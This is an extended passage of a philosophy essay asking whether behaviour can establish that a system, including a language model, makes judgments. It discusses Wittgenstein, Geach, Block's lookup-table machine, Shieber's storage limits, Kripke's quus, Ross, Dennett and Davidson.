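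This is awkward for a behaviourist, who would have to explain why a description of two compatible facts sounds like a contradiction. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, sharpens the difficulty by reversing the sentence. "I believe that Stalin is a benevolent leader, but he isn't" is a kind of contradiction. But someone in Stalin's Russia could have told a trusted friend, "I tend to behave as if Stalin were a benevolent leader, but he isn't", and explained that he wanted to stay alive. Only the first remark is absurd, so the two can't mean the same thing.

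Wittgenstein's explanation resembles his account of pain. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him to say "I'm in pain", which replaces the cry and doesn't describe it. Similarly, when Ruth says "I believe it's raining", she ordinarily expresses her judgment about the weather, perhaps with some hesitation, rather than reporting her own behaviour. So the speaker of Moore's sentence makes a claim and takes it back. Wittgenstein added that if there were a verb meaning "to believe falsely", nobody would have a use for "I believe falsely".

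The behaviourist also wouldn't predict how people find out what they believe. Hacker points out that people who are unsure whether they believe something usually consider the evidence for it, not evidence about themselves. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, not at the umbrella in her hand. If the question were about a pattern of behaviour, she ought to study her own behaviour, and her brother might be able to answer better than she could.

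A behaviourist can reply that asserting something is itself typical behaviour of someone who believes it. When Ruth asserts that it is raining, she gives her listener evidence against the second half of Moore's sentence, much as someone who says aloud "I am not speaking" gives evidence against what he says. This reply explains a good deal, but it doesn't deal with the man who praises Stalin, because he is disposed to assert that Stalin is benevolent, yet nobody would say that he believes it. To exclude him, the behaviourist has to count only *sincere* assertions, and a sincere assertion is one that the speaker believes.

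Wittgenstein's account can't be complete either, if it means that "I believe" never describes the speaker. Someone who says "If I believe it will rain, I'll take an umbrella" isn't expressing a judgment about the weather. In the 1960s, Geach raised this kind of objection against theories that explain a word by what speakers do when they utter it. Also, if Ruth says "I believe it will rain" and her brother says "She believes it will rain", they agree about what Ruth believes. It seems best to say that her sentence is true or false of her, but she normally uses it to express her view of the weather.

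Wittgenstein noticed that "Suppose I believe it is raining" differs from "Suppose it is raining". He also allowed that a person might, in strange circumstances, learn what he believed by listening to himself. Such a person could sensibly say "It is raining and I don't believe it", but he would sound like two people speaking through one mouth.

### Hacker on what belief is not

Hacker draws a more general conclusion, that belief is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. David Hume held that believing something means having a certain feeling along with the idea of it. Hacker objects, among other things, that we can ask for someone's reasons for a belief but not for a sensation.

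Wittgenstein reserves the phrase "mental state" for conditions such as anxiety, cheerfulness and concentration. These end when a person falls asleep, and a distraction can interrupt them. If Ruth believes that it will rain, her belief doesn't end when she falls asleep, a distraction can't interrupt it, and hours of believing it can't wear her out.

Hacker argues that belief is not a disposition, because the two explain behaviour differently. Saying that Ruth took the umbrella because she is cautious mentions one of her traits, while saying that she took it because she believed it would rain gives what she regarded as her reason. Like Geach, he adds that we can tell what people will do from their beliefs only if we also know their goals.

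Hacker objects to the fallback view that belief is a tendency to act *as if* something were true. He doubts that this means anything more than acting as if one *believed* it. He also doesn't think belief can be defined as a readiness to act that way if the occasion arose, since a person sworn to secrecy may believe something and be committed to never showing it. He thinks belief need not belong to any general category, and that we would do better to describe what we use the word for.

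Several of these arguments depend on how English speakers use "state" and "disposition", so they have little force against philosophers who use the words more broadly. Price was willing to say that sealing wax has a disposition for ten seconds, and a functionalist who calls belief a state means something that can last through sleep. Hacker's points about reasons and goals are more serious, because they concern the role of beliefs in explaining action, whatever we call beliefs. None of his arguments counts against treating judgment as an event, and he accepts that people can often say when they reached a conclusion.

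### Dolls, spirits and machines

In section 281 the objector asks whether Wittgenstein is saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that we can say that something has sensations, sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. He finds it hard even to understand the idea that a stone is in pain, but with a wriggling fly the difficulty disappears and pain "seems able to get a foothold". Hacker's *Men, minds and machines* (1990) extends the point to many words for the mind, which apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them.

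In section 359, Wittgenstein asks "Could a machine think?" and then whether the human body is such a machine. In the next section an objector insists that a machine can't think, and Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He says we describe something as thinking only if it is a human being or like one, though we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. So he isn't predicting that engineers will fail, and he doesn't rule out that a machine enough like a person could think. He calls it a secondary use of "pain" when we apply the word to dolls, because children who pity a doll are borrowing from the way we talk about people. Someone who says that a chess program "thinks its bishop is in danger" may be borrowing in the same way.

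Much then depends on which resemblances to a person matter. A language model often writes much as a person would, but it has no face and doesn't wince or get wet. Wittgenstein died before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation, and he gives no rule in these remarks for weighing one resemblance against another.

Geach makes a more definite claim in section 25 of *Mental Acts*, but only about "sensuous" experience such as seeing, hearing, fear and pain. He argues that our concepts of these experiences apply only as part of a complicated web that includes concepts of physical objects and of behaviour. For example, our concept of seeing is connected with eyes, light, and reaching for things or walking round them. Geach says that this isn't behaviourism, and he is right, because concepts can depend on one another without any of them being definable by the rest. But if we apply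 such concepts to disembodied spirits or machines, he says, "we do not know what we are doing". He means that we haven't given the words a sense in those cases, not that the machine feels nothing.

His argument doesn't carry over easily to judgment. Geach models judging on saying, and a language model at least produces sentences, answers questions about them and draws conclusions from them. It does far more of what normally goes with judging than of what goes with seeing. We would still have to decide whether the model *says* anything, since a gramophone also produces sentences. Saul Kripke argued from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules that even a long record of fitting answers may be compatible with more than one meaning, or with none.

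On Geach's own theory, some judgments do depend on sense-experience. He thinks that a judgment about something we can see or hear has a general content, and that its connection with the judge's sense-experience makes it about that particular thing. The sensory setting in which a judgment occurs also determines the time it refers to. On this theory, a system without senses couldn't judge, as Ruth does, that *that* cloud will bring rain this afternoon, but the theory doesn't rule out its judging that there is no largest prime number.

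Criteria are harder to rely on when we apply them to something unlike a human being. We treat Ruth's remark as showing what she thinks because we learned the word "think" among people like her, and we know roughly what would defeat that criterion, such as learning that she was joking or on stage, or finding a hidden umbrella. Developers train a language model on what people have written, so its output will include the sentences that serve as criteria among people, whether or not it judges anything. We have no settled idea of what would defeat those criteria in its case. The model may also lack the surroundings that sincerity requires, just as a dog can't pretend because it lacks the surroundings that pretending requires.

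It doesn't help to say that a machine judges if it does the same thing as Ruth. Wittgenstein discusses someone who explains "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We know what "the same time" means in London, but not when to say it of the sun. People could agree on a rule for telling the time there, and on a rule for when to say that language models judge. But they couldn't work out from our present criteria which rule to adopt, because those criteria developed around human beings.

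## Can two systems behave alike when only one of them judges?

Neither Geach's argument from variety nor Wittgenstein's remarks on machines settles whether two systems could match in everything they do and would do while only one makes judgments. Philosophers have mostly approached the question by inventing examples, and one of the best known is about pain.

### The super-Spartans

In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-Spartans" who feel and dislike pain as much as anyone else but think it shameful to show it. The adults have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they will still mention a pain in a calm voice. Putnam then imagined "super-super-Spartans", who don't even mention pain and pretend not to know what it is.

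If such people are possible, a creature can be in pain without being disposed to behave in any of the ways behaviourists connect with pain. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), adds the opposite case of perfect pretenders, who are disposed to behave as if they were in pain but feel nothing. A behaviourist might reply that the super-super-Spartans would scream if they stopped being ashamed to. That is probably true, but shame is a mental state, so the reply is circular in the same way as adding a person's wants to the analysis of belief.

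Putnam's example carries over to judgment only in part. A super-super-Spartan could conclude that it will rain and never let anyone know. But hiding pain takes judgment, because when a stranger asks about it, the super-super-Spartan has to recognise the question and work out which answer will give nothing away. Their behaviour therefore expresses plenty of judgments even while it hides the ones about pain. It is much harder to imagine someone who acts on purpose all day and whose behaviour is unrelated to any judgment they make.

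Complete paralysis does separate judgment from the disposition to behave. A paralysed woman may conclude that it will rain but have no disposition to say or do anything about it. Block thinks a behaviourist can handle this case by speaking of capacities instead of dispositions, because the woman still has the capacity to answer sensibly even though she can't exercise it while paralysed.

Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, and someone who expects sunshine can pretend to expect rain. But a system that makes no judgments at all could not pretend to make them, because pretending requires judging what a person who wasn't pretending would do. Block makes a similar point about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, not cleverness. He concludes that the usual counterexamples do not refute one form of behaviourism, which holds that anything with the capacity to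 behave intelligently is intelligent. To refute it, he needed a system that behaves intelligently without thinking, and therefore without pretending.

### Turing's test

The idea that intelligent conversation is enough for intelligence goes back to Alan Turing. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains, the machine tries to make the interrogator mistake it for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He treated success as sufficient for thinking but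 not necessary, since a machine might think in a way very different from ours and fail the test for that reason.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cites Jones and Bergen for the view that language models have passed the Turing test and Gary Marcus for the view that they haven't. Rapaport thinks the question is badly put, because there are only various tests resembling Turing's. An ordinary person having a friendly chat may mistake a program for a human when an expert looking for its weaknesses would not.

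Block had a related worry, that human judges can be fooled. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people are, so Block gave the behaviourist a better definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He allowed the behaviourist to assume that "sensibly" could be defined without mental terms, which he thought very doubtful. Then he described an unintelligent machine that satisfies the definition.

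### A table of every conversation

Suppose a large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always makes sense. To give that party a definite personality, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues until the hour is up.

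If an interrogator types that there is black cloud in the west and the washing is still out, the machine might print "Then bring it in, it's going to pour." The machine has only matched one string of letters with another, and nothing in it has concluded that it will rain. The programmer who wrote the reply need not have concluded that either. She may have written it years ago, judging only that Aunt Bertha would say it. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that seems right.

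Block rejects the objection that any program's intelligence is really that of its programmers. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own although we owe it partly to our parents. But if the table machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem a genius to anyone watching only one board.

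The copying isn't essential, though. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because it would still only look things up. This version also meets a condition proposed in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), that no sentient beings created the table by acting out the responses.

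Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour involves no thinking. He accepts that a creature can think without working as we do. He imagines Martians who behave much as we do and contribute to our journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

He also extends the example from conversation to everything a person does. A Martian's eyes might work like a film camera, passing on pictures made up of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle make a table that lists a suitable movement for each sequence and put it in a robot. The table must be finite, but so is a human life, so for any lifetime there is a table long enough to match it. If Block is right, a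 person and a robot could behave alike in every situation that could arise in that time, and only the person would make judgments.

### Could anyone build it?

The table would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible 100-word exchanges. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, but the interrogator may type gibberish, and the machine needs a reply to it. Even if the machine stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, and the interrogator types half of the hundred words, it needs about 10^235 replies. Block mentions a figure of 10^1500 for an hour's conversation, counting only sentences that make sense.

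The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation such a machine could keep up. He used a much lower estimate of the number of possible conversations. English is fairly predictable, so he assumed that each word carries about 5 bits of information, as much as a choice among 32 equally likely words. People speak about 200 words a minute, which makes roughly 16.7 bits a second. So each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, a store of *B* bits lasts for

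*t* = log₂(*B*) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber began with an absurdly generous limit on storage, one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. His results include these:

| Size of the store | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time needed to fetch a reply | One bit per Planck-sized cube | 37 seconds |
| The largest store that light could cross and return in time | One bit per Planck-sized cube | 27 seconds |
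| One mile in radius | One bit per Planck-sized cube | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius | A million million bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The machine can't use the whole universe because no signal travels faster than light, and a reply stored too far away would arrive after the conversation had ended. A bigger store would hardly help anyway, since the first figure would rise by only about half a second in a universe with ten times the radius. Shieber remarks in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a test of a few seconds is not a Turing test.

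Block's answer to this kind of objection is that behaviourists offered an account of what "intelligence" means, and such an account is refuted if an unintelligent machine with the right capacity is even *logically* possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, he says, the table might fit inside a human head. People in that world could use the word "intelligent" just as we do, and it still wouldn't apply to the machine. So Shieber's calculation doesn't save the behaviourist's definition.

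It does help the test as evidence, which is all that Shieber wants. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber grants that Block is right in principle and asks what a practical test can establish. He compares testing a system with throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 darts out of 100 land on red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a system can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible prompts, the chance that it will reply sensibly to at least three quarters of *k* prompts picked at random is less than e^(−*k*/16). For 100 prompts that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. Human interrogators don't pick their questions at random, and they may well choose ones that many people have asked before, so these figures don't apply directly to an ordinary conversation. But they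 show that a finite test can give overwhelming evidence of a general capacity.

If a system has that capacity and keeps it up for an hour, we can be as sure as we are of anything in physics that it isn't using Block's table. It must be producing its replies in a way that needs less storage. That way may or may not involve judgment, and Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument. Block also proposed unthinking machines that would need much less storage than the table, such as a computer that works out what you would say by simulating every particle in your body. It is far less obvious that this machine wouldn't think. Shieber reports that Block later said he had gone too far in a similar claim about a machine that works from a description of your psychology.

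The evidence also depends on physics. We can rule out the table because we know roughly how much information fits into a given space. In Block's world of infinitely divisible matter, the same transcript would be much weaker evidence of thought. Hardly anyone doubts the physics, so this makes little practical difference, but even here behaviour alone isn't enough to show that a system thinks.

The point has some practical interest for language models, because critics often suspect them of repeating what they have memorised. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that researchers should try to refute the hypothesis that a model is a "Blockhead", the philosophers' name for Block's machine. They argue that the models can recite long passages from their training text but can also combine patterns from it into something new. A model certainly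 can't store a complete table. Llama 2, one model they mention, has 70 billion adjustable numbers. Stored at 16 bits each, these take up about 10^12 bits, which on Shieber's assumptions would cover a conversation of eight words. A model a thousand times larger would cover ten words. But a model might still answer some of a tester's questions from memory and use cruder tricks for others.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle went further than Block and argued that no computer program is enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room where people pass him questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows English instructions for matching symbols with other symbols and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find fluent, yet he understands none of them. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of what produces the answers, and the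 whole system, including the instructions and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. His opponents can say that a system inside him would then understand Chinese even though he didn't. That sounds odd, but Searle needs a reason to reject it other than that *he* doesn't understand. Block's example is more convincing because we know how little his machine does, whereas Searle's instructions might be as complicated as the workings of a brain.

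### Plus and quus

A table and a person differ in whether they judge anything. Two systems that behave alike might both make judgments but judge different things. Kripke raised a problem of this kind about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Suppose that Ruth has never added numbers as large as 57. (She surely has, but there are some numbers larger than any she has ever added, and the example would work just as well with those.) Kripke defines a function called "quus", which he writes as a plus sign in a circle:

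*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Ruth has done so far fits both plus and quus. For example, 3 plus 4 and 3 quus 4 are both 7. Now someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her she is wrong, because she has always meant *quus* by "plus" and so should have answered 5. This is a crazy suggestion, but her record of answers certainly doesn't refute it, and it is hard to find any other fact about her past that does.

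One reply to the sceptic is that Ruth was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. That would refute the sceptic if what she means depends on all her possible behaviour, but Kripke argues that dispositions aren't enough, partly because they are finite. Some numbers are so long that Ruth would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer to sums that include them. If quus differs from plus only for numbers of that size, both functions fit every answer she would ever give.

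People are also disposed to make mistakes. Perhaps Ruth tends to forget to carry when she adds 58 and 67, and would answer 115. If she meant whatever function matched her dispositions, 115 would be the right answer for her, but it is a mistake. Her dispositions determine only the answer she will give, not the one she *ought* to give, which depends on what she means by "plus".

We can't correct for this by asking what Ruth would say if she had unlimited time and memory and never made errors. Nobody knows what a person with a brain larger than the solar system would say about anything. And an error is an answer that doesn't fit the function Ruth means, so we can't exclude errors until we know which function she means. Chisholm met a similar circle when he tried to work out which animals Karl means by "Hund".

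A better defence starts from how people add. Ruth knows the sums of single digits and carries from one column to the next. These steps work for numbers of any length, and she is disposed to correct herself when someone points out that she forgot to carry. So a finite set of dispositions might amount to a grasp of addition in general. But the sceptic can ask the same question about these steps. Perhaps Ruth has always used "carry" to mean something that agrees with carrying up to a billion columns and differs after that.

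"Plus" is the simpler hypothesis, which would be a good reason to guess that Ruth means plus if there were a fact about what she means. The sceptic denies that there is such a fact, so appealing to simplicity doesn't help. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answers that no fact about Ruth on her own settles what she means, but that we are entitled to say she means plus because her answers agree with ours.

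If the sceptic's argument works, it applies to everyone, so it counts as much against the claim that Ruth judges as against the claim that any machine does. It therefore doesn't give us a pair of systems of which only one judges.

### Does a calculator add?

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, tried to show that it applies to machines and not to Ruth. He agreed that nothing physical determines whether a machine is adding or computing something like quus. Kripke concluded that there is no fact about which it is doing, but Ross thought he should have concluded that the machine isn't adding. His argument goes roughly like this:

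1. When a person adds, what they do is definitely adding, and not some incompatible function that happens to give the same answer.
2. No physical process is definitely a case of one such function and not of another.
3. So a person's adding is not wholly a physical process.

Ross supports the first premise by appealing to what valid reasoning requires. Ruth might reason that if there is black cloud it will rain, that there is black cloud, and so that it will rain. This is valid because no argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross says that if it were indeterminate whether she was using that form or another that sometimes fails, her reasoning wouldn't be valid. Similarly, adding two numbers means doing something that would give the right total for any other numbers, however long, even though a person may make mistakes in practice.

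To support the second premise, Ross uses functions like quus. One such function agrees with addition for the next 10^40 years and then gives totals that are one too high. Everything a calculator does before it wears out fits both this function and addition. Ross says that examining its internal workings doesn't settle which one it computes, because they fit both as well. He concludes that calculators only simulate adding, and that they add "the way puppets walk".

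If Ross is right, Ruth and a calculator could give the same answers for as long as they both last, and only Ruth would be adding. He thinks the same holds for judging and every other kind of thinking, though he admits this is harder to show. He would then not need Block's gigantic table, since any machine that matched a person's behaviour would serve as an example.

But the argument seems to prove too much. Ruth also gives only finitely many answers, and her brain is as physical as a calculator's circuits. Whatever function we attribute to her based on her behaviour or her neurons, a rival function will fit just as well. So if this kind of indeterminacy shows that calculators don't add, it also gives us reason to say that people don't.

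Ross replies that it would be absurd to deny that we add, because we would have to give up logic and mathematics too. He also argues that the denial is self-defeating. Anyone who says that people only simulate adding must be able to think of adding itself to say what people can't do, and that thought is already as definite as the act they are denying.

This works only if a thought has to exclude every rival function before it can be about addition, and critics need not accept that. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to think that reasoning needs what Ross calls "pure forms". Ruth may mean addition because of how she learned it, how other people correct her, and how she uses sums to count her change, even if none of this rules out every strange alternative with mathematical certainty. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends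 Ross against several other critics and fills in parts of the argument that Ross left sketchy.

It is also unclear how making the process immaterial would help. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a mental state unlike any other. He found it mysterious how a state in a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Ross insists that thoughts do this, but he doesn't explain how an immaterial act can do what a physical one can't.

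A more ordinary reason for saying that a calculator computes plus is that its manufacturer designed it to add, so if it displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57, it has gone wrong. Ross could say that this only moves the definite thought into the designers' minds. Those who think that learning or evolution can give a state its content would say that Ruth's history does for her what the designers did for the calculator. Both accounts rely on something beyond what the calculator or Ruth does and would do.

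Even if Ross is right, his argument wouldn't help anyone tell which systems judge. He relies on the certainty each of us has about our own thinking, and Ruth has no such certainty about her brother's. Her brother's answers and brain fit as many rival functions as the calculator does, so she needs another reason to believe that he adds and the calculator doesn't.

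## If a judgment is not behaviour, can behaviour still prove that one was made?

When Ruth's brother adds up a restaurant bill, she is sure that he is adding, even though she can't rule out every strange hypothesis about what he is doing. Most of her evidence is what he says and does. If Geach is right, his judgment that the bill comes to 125 pounds is not a pattern in that behaviour, but she may still be able to tell from the behaviour that he made it.

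### The missing premise

A critic who argues that behaviour cannot prove a judgment was made, because judgment cannot be reduced to behaviour, needs a further premise. One candidate is that only the things a judgment consists in can establish that it was made. That principle is false in general, since spots can reveal measles even though measles does not consist in having spots.

The critic might instead demand stricter proof, so that behaviour establishes a judgment only if it could not have occurred without one. Block's table of conversations would then show that no conversation establishes a judgment. But the same standard would prevent a doctor from ever establishing that a patient has measles, since something else could conceivably cause the spots. The evidence claim is worth arguing about only if "establish" means what it means in a clinic or a court, where a doubt counts only if it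 has some basis.

On that ordinary standard, the argument has to go something like this:

1. No description of behaviour in non-mental terms says what it is to make a given judgment.
2. If so, then whatever a system does, it would have been about as likely to do it without making the judgment.
3. So behaviour alone cannot establish that a system made the judgment.

Geach gives no argument for the second step. His examples of the corrupt gardener and Dr Johnson show how little one action proves, which leaves open how much a lifetime of behaviour could prove. How likely a piece of behaviour is without judgment depends on what else could have produced it. That may be different for a person, a parrot and a computer program, and we can't find it out by analysing the concept of judgment.

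Philosophers have resisted the second step in two ways. Interpretationists say that if treating a system as a rational believer works well enough, the system has everything judgment requires. Others accept that it could still lack something judgment requires, but argue that judgment is often the best explanation of what a system does.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known interpretationist is Daniel Dennett. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from the laws of physics, which in principle works for anything, but in practice is hopeless for an animal. We can assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the "intentional stance", which means working out what it ought to believe and want, given its senses,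 needs and history, and predicting that it will act rationally on that basis. An animal that hasn't drunk all day and can see a pond ought to want water and believe that there is some in the pond. We predict that it will go there, unless it also believes that a lion is waiting beside the pond.

At first Dennett kept this separate from whether the thing really has beliefs. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which he calls some computers "intentional systems" whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. He later dropped the distinction and wrote, in a sentence Frankish quotes, that anything the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

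Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered the worry that this makes beliefs only convenient fictions by comparing them with centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us work out whether the chair will tip over, even though it is not a physical part and may lie in the empty air under the seat. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He also proposed that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more economically than by listing them item by item, even if the description gets a few items wrong. "Ruth thinks it will rain" is such a description of a morning in which she fetches a bucket, leaves the car unwashed and bets against the cricket.

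Dennett thus uses the same variety that Geach held against Ryle. If nothing in the movements themselves connects the bucket with the bet, then a belief that connects them is worth attributing. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests making this a rule, the "unity condition", which allows mental concepts only where they bring together episodes that are otherwise unlike. A thermostat fails this condition because we can describe everything it does by saying that it turns the heating on below a certain temperature. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple case, though he thought we shouldn't say that it has beliefs about rooms or heat. The unity condition seems better, since it explains why talk of a thermostat's beliefs strikes most people as a joke.

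Dennett's theory is about belief, but it can accommodate judgment. If the best interpretation of Ruth's morning is that she began to believe at nine o'clock that it would rain, then at about nine she judged that it would. This method will miss judgments that make no difference to what she does or would do.

Dennett agrees with Geach that we have to attribute wants together with beliefs. He starts by asking what the system ought to want, given what it needs. This works for the thirsty animal, but the animal's need for water is a fact of biology, so the evidence is no longer behaviour alone. Frankish considers systems without needs. He attributes to a chess computer only the want to play chess, and to a language model only the want to play a "chat game" of giving cooperative replies, because informing or warning anyone would do the model no good. He thinks that if we had only people's words,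 it might be enough to interpret them in the same way. We attribute more wants to people because their words fit with the rest of what they do.

Anna and Ben, who make all the same choices but disagree about the weather, are a harder case for Dennett. In *Real Patterns*, he accepts that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, with no deeper fact to show which of them is right. His view is consistent, but it is hard to accept that when Anna thinks it probably won't rain, there is no fact about whether she thinks so.

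The lookup machine is an even harder case for Dennett's definition. If we treat it as Aunt Bertha, who thinks that black cloud means rain, we can predict roughly what it will reply, which nobody could do by reading through the table. By Dennett's definition, it therefore has beliefs. A defender can accept this or reply that the machine could never exist, and Shieber's figures support the second reply. But then the definition gives the right results only because, in our world, anything we can predict this way must be doing something more complicated inside than looking up answers. That is a reason to treat successful prediction as evidence of belief rather than as what it is to have a belief.

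### Davidson and the stranger's language

The philosopher Donald Davidson began from the problem of understanding someone whose language nobody has translated. He called this "radical interpretation". Suppose that Ruth knows no German and has no dictionary. She notices that Karl accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when it isn't. She can conclude that the sentence means "It is raining" only if Karl is usually right about the weather. If he were always wrong about whether it was raining, the sentence would mean that it is dry.

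An interpreter therefore can't discover what Karl means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson's solution was to work out both together, assuming that Karl is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. This assumption is the "principle of charity". It lets the interpreter conclude that "Hund" means *dog* and that Karl made a mistake the evening he called a fox "Hund", because that interpretation makes the best sense of everything else he says.

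In the introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell describes his "Unified Theory", which covers wants as well as beliefs and meaning. It adds an account of meaning to the decision theories of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey. An interpreter starts by learning which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. From enough of these preferences, the interpreter tries to work out what the sentences mean and how strongly the speaker believes and wants various things.

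This kind of evidence can distinguish Anna from Ben. We can ask each of them which would be worse, getting soaked without an umbrella or carrying one on a dry day. Anna gives the soaking −10 and the useless umbrella −1, so she would rather carry the umbrella. Ben gives them −2.5 and −4, so he would rather get soaked. Their choices never revealed this difference because they could not choose the weather.

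However, we reveal our preferences about things we can't choose mainly through what we say, and the interpreter has to assume that Ben is answering sincerely. Preferring a sentence to be true is also a mental attitude. So Davidson builds Geach's point about wants into his method rather than refuting it, and gives up on describing the evidence in wholly non-mental terms.

The interpreter must also rely on her own values. According to Cavell, Davidson held that understanding another person requires shared evaluations as well as shared beliefs. Shared values could be one way to fill the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann found between behaviour and wants. A sceptic will say that we are then only reading ourselves into other people. Davidson answered that this complaint would be fair if we had some other idea of what their beliefs and wants are really like. He thought we have none, so the best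 interpretation is as objective as anything could be. This conclusion goes further than his method requires. Ruth can use her own values as a guide to Karl's because people tend to be alike, and still suppose that her best interpretation would get some of his wants wrong.

### Words on a screen

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson argued that typed answers are not enough to show that a computer thinks. This may seem surprising from someone who thinks that beliefs are whatever the best interpretation attributes. In Cavell's summary, the answers are evidence that the machine has the syntax right (roughly, that it puts words together properly), but not that it means anything by them. To find out what a speaker means, an interpreter has to observe what in their shared surroundings causes the speaker's responses. Ruth could begin to interpret "Es regnet" because she could see the rain as well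 as hear Karl. If she had only a printout of his remarks, she could learn which sentences tend to go together, but not which was about rain.

The interrogator in Turing's test faces the same difficulty, even though the machine answers in English. She knows what English speakers mean by those words, but whether the machine means the same thing is the point in dispute.

Davidson objected that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas the usual complaint against behaviourism is that it ignores what goes on inside. A robot that remarked on the rain as it got wet would supply some of what he wanted, and that evidence would still be behavioural. But he also thought that a speaker needs a history of dealing with other people and with things, which is not part of present behaviour. In 1987 he had imagined a flash of lightning that turns a dead tree in a swamp into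 an exact copy of him. The copy would go home and greet his friends, but he held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned any of its words.

So Davidson has a firm answer to the lookup machine. If it communicates only through a screen, it has no connection with the things it appears to talk about. If Block's programmers put the lookup table into a robot, the robot will respond to real rain, but it won't have learned to do so from rain. We couldn't discover this by watching the robot, because it behaves just like one that did learn from rain, so we would have to know how the programmers made it.

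Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that a machine doesn't think merely because it gives the right answers, but he rejects Davidson's reason. He argues that a system with a missing connection to the world lacks certain concepts but can still think. He imagines a copy of a man called John, formed by chance in a sandstorm. The copy can't mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing has ever connected it with him, but it may still have plenty of other thoughts. To grasp the concept of a leg, one must know what legs do but need not have encountered any, and mathematics seems to require no contact with particular objects. He says a disembodied copy of Einstein's brain would obviously not be stupid, even if it failed to refer to anything when it tried to think about Socrates.

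Kuczynski seems right that some thoughts would survive. But his most persuasive examples are brains, which we already believe think, so we can't use them to decide whether the words on a screen came from something that thinks. Davidson also argued that nothing can think without the concept of a mistake, and that only creatures who communicate with others can acquire that concept. A brain that had never communicated with anyone would be a counterexample only if we were already sure that it was thinking.

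Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, concludes that language models challenge Davidson's objection but don't overcome it, and recommends tests that take account of interaction and context. The models are indirectly connected with rain, because many of the people who wrote their training text had been out in it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some philosophers think a model's words can refer to things through a chain of this kind, as Ruth can refer to Plato although she knows of him only from books. Others doubt it, because a speaker who passes on a name may need to intend to use it as others did. Even if the chain is enough for reference, it is not enough for judgment, since a printing press can produce the sentence "Plato was wise", which refers to Plato, without judging that he was wise.

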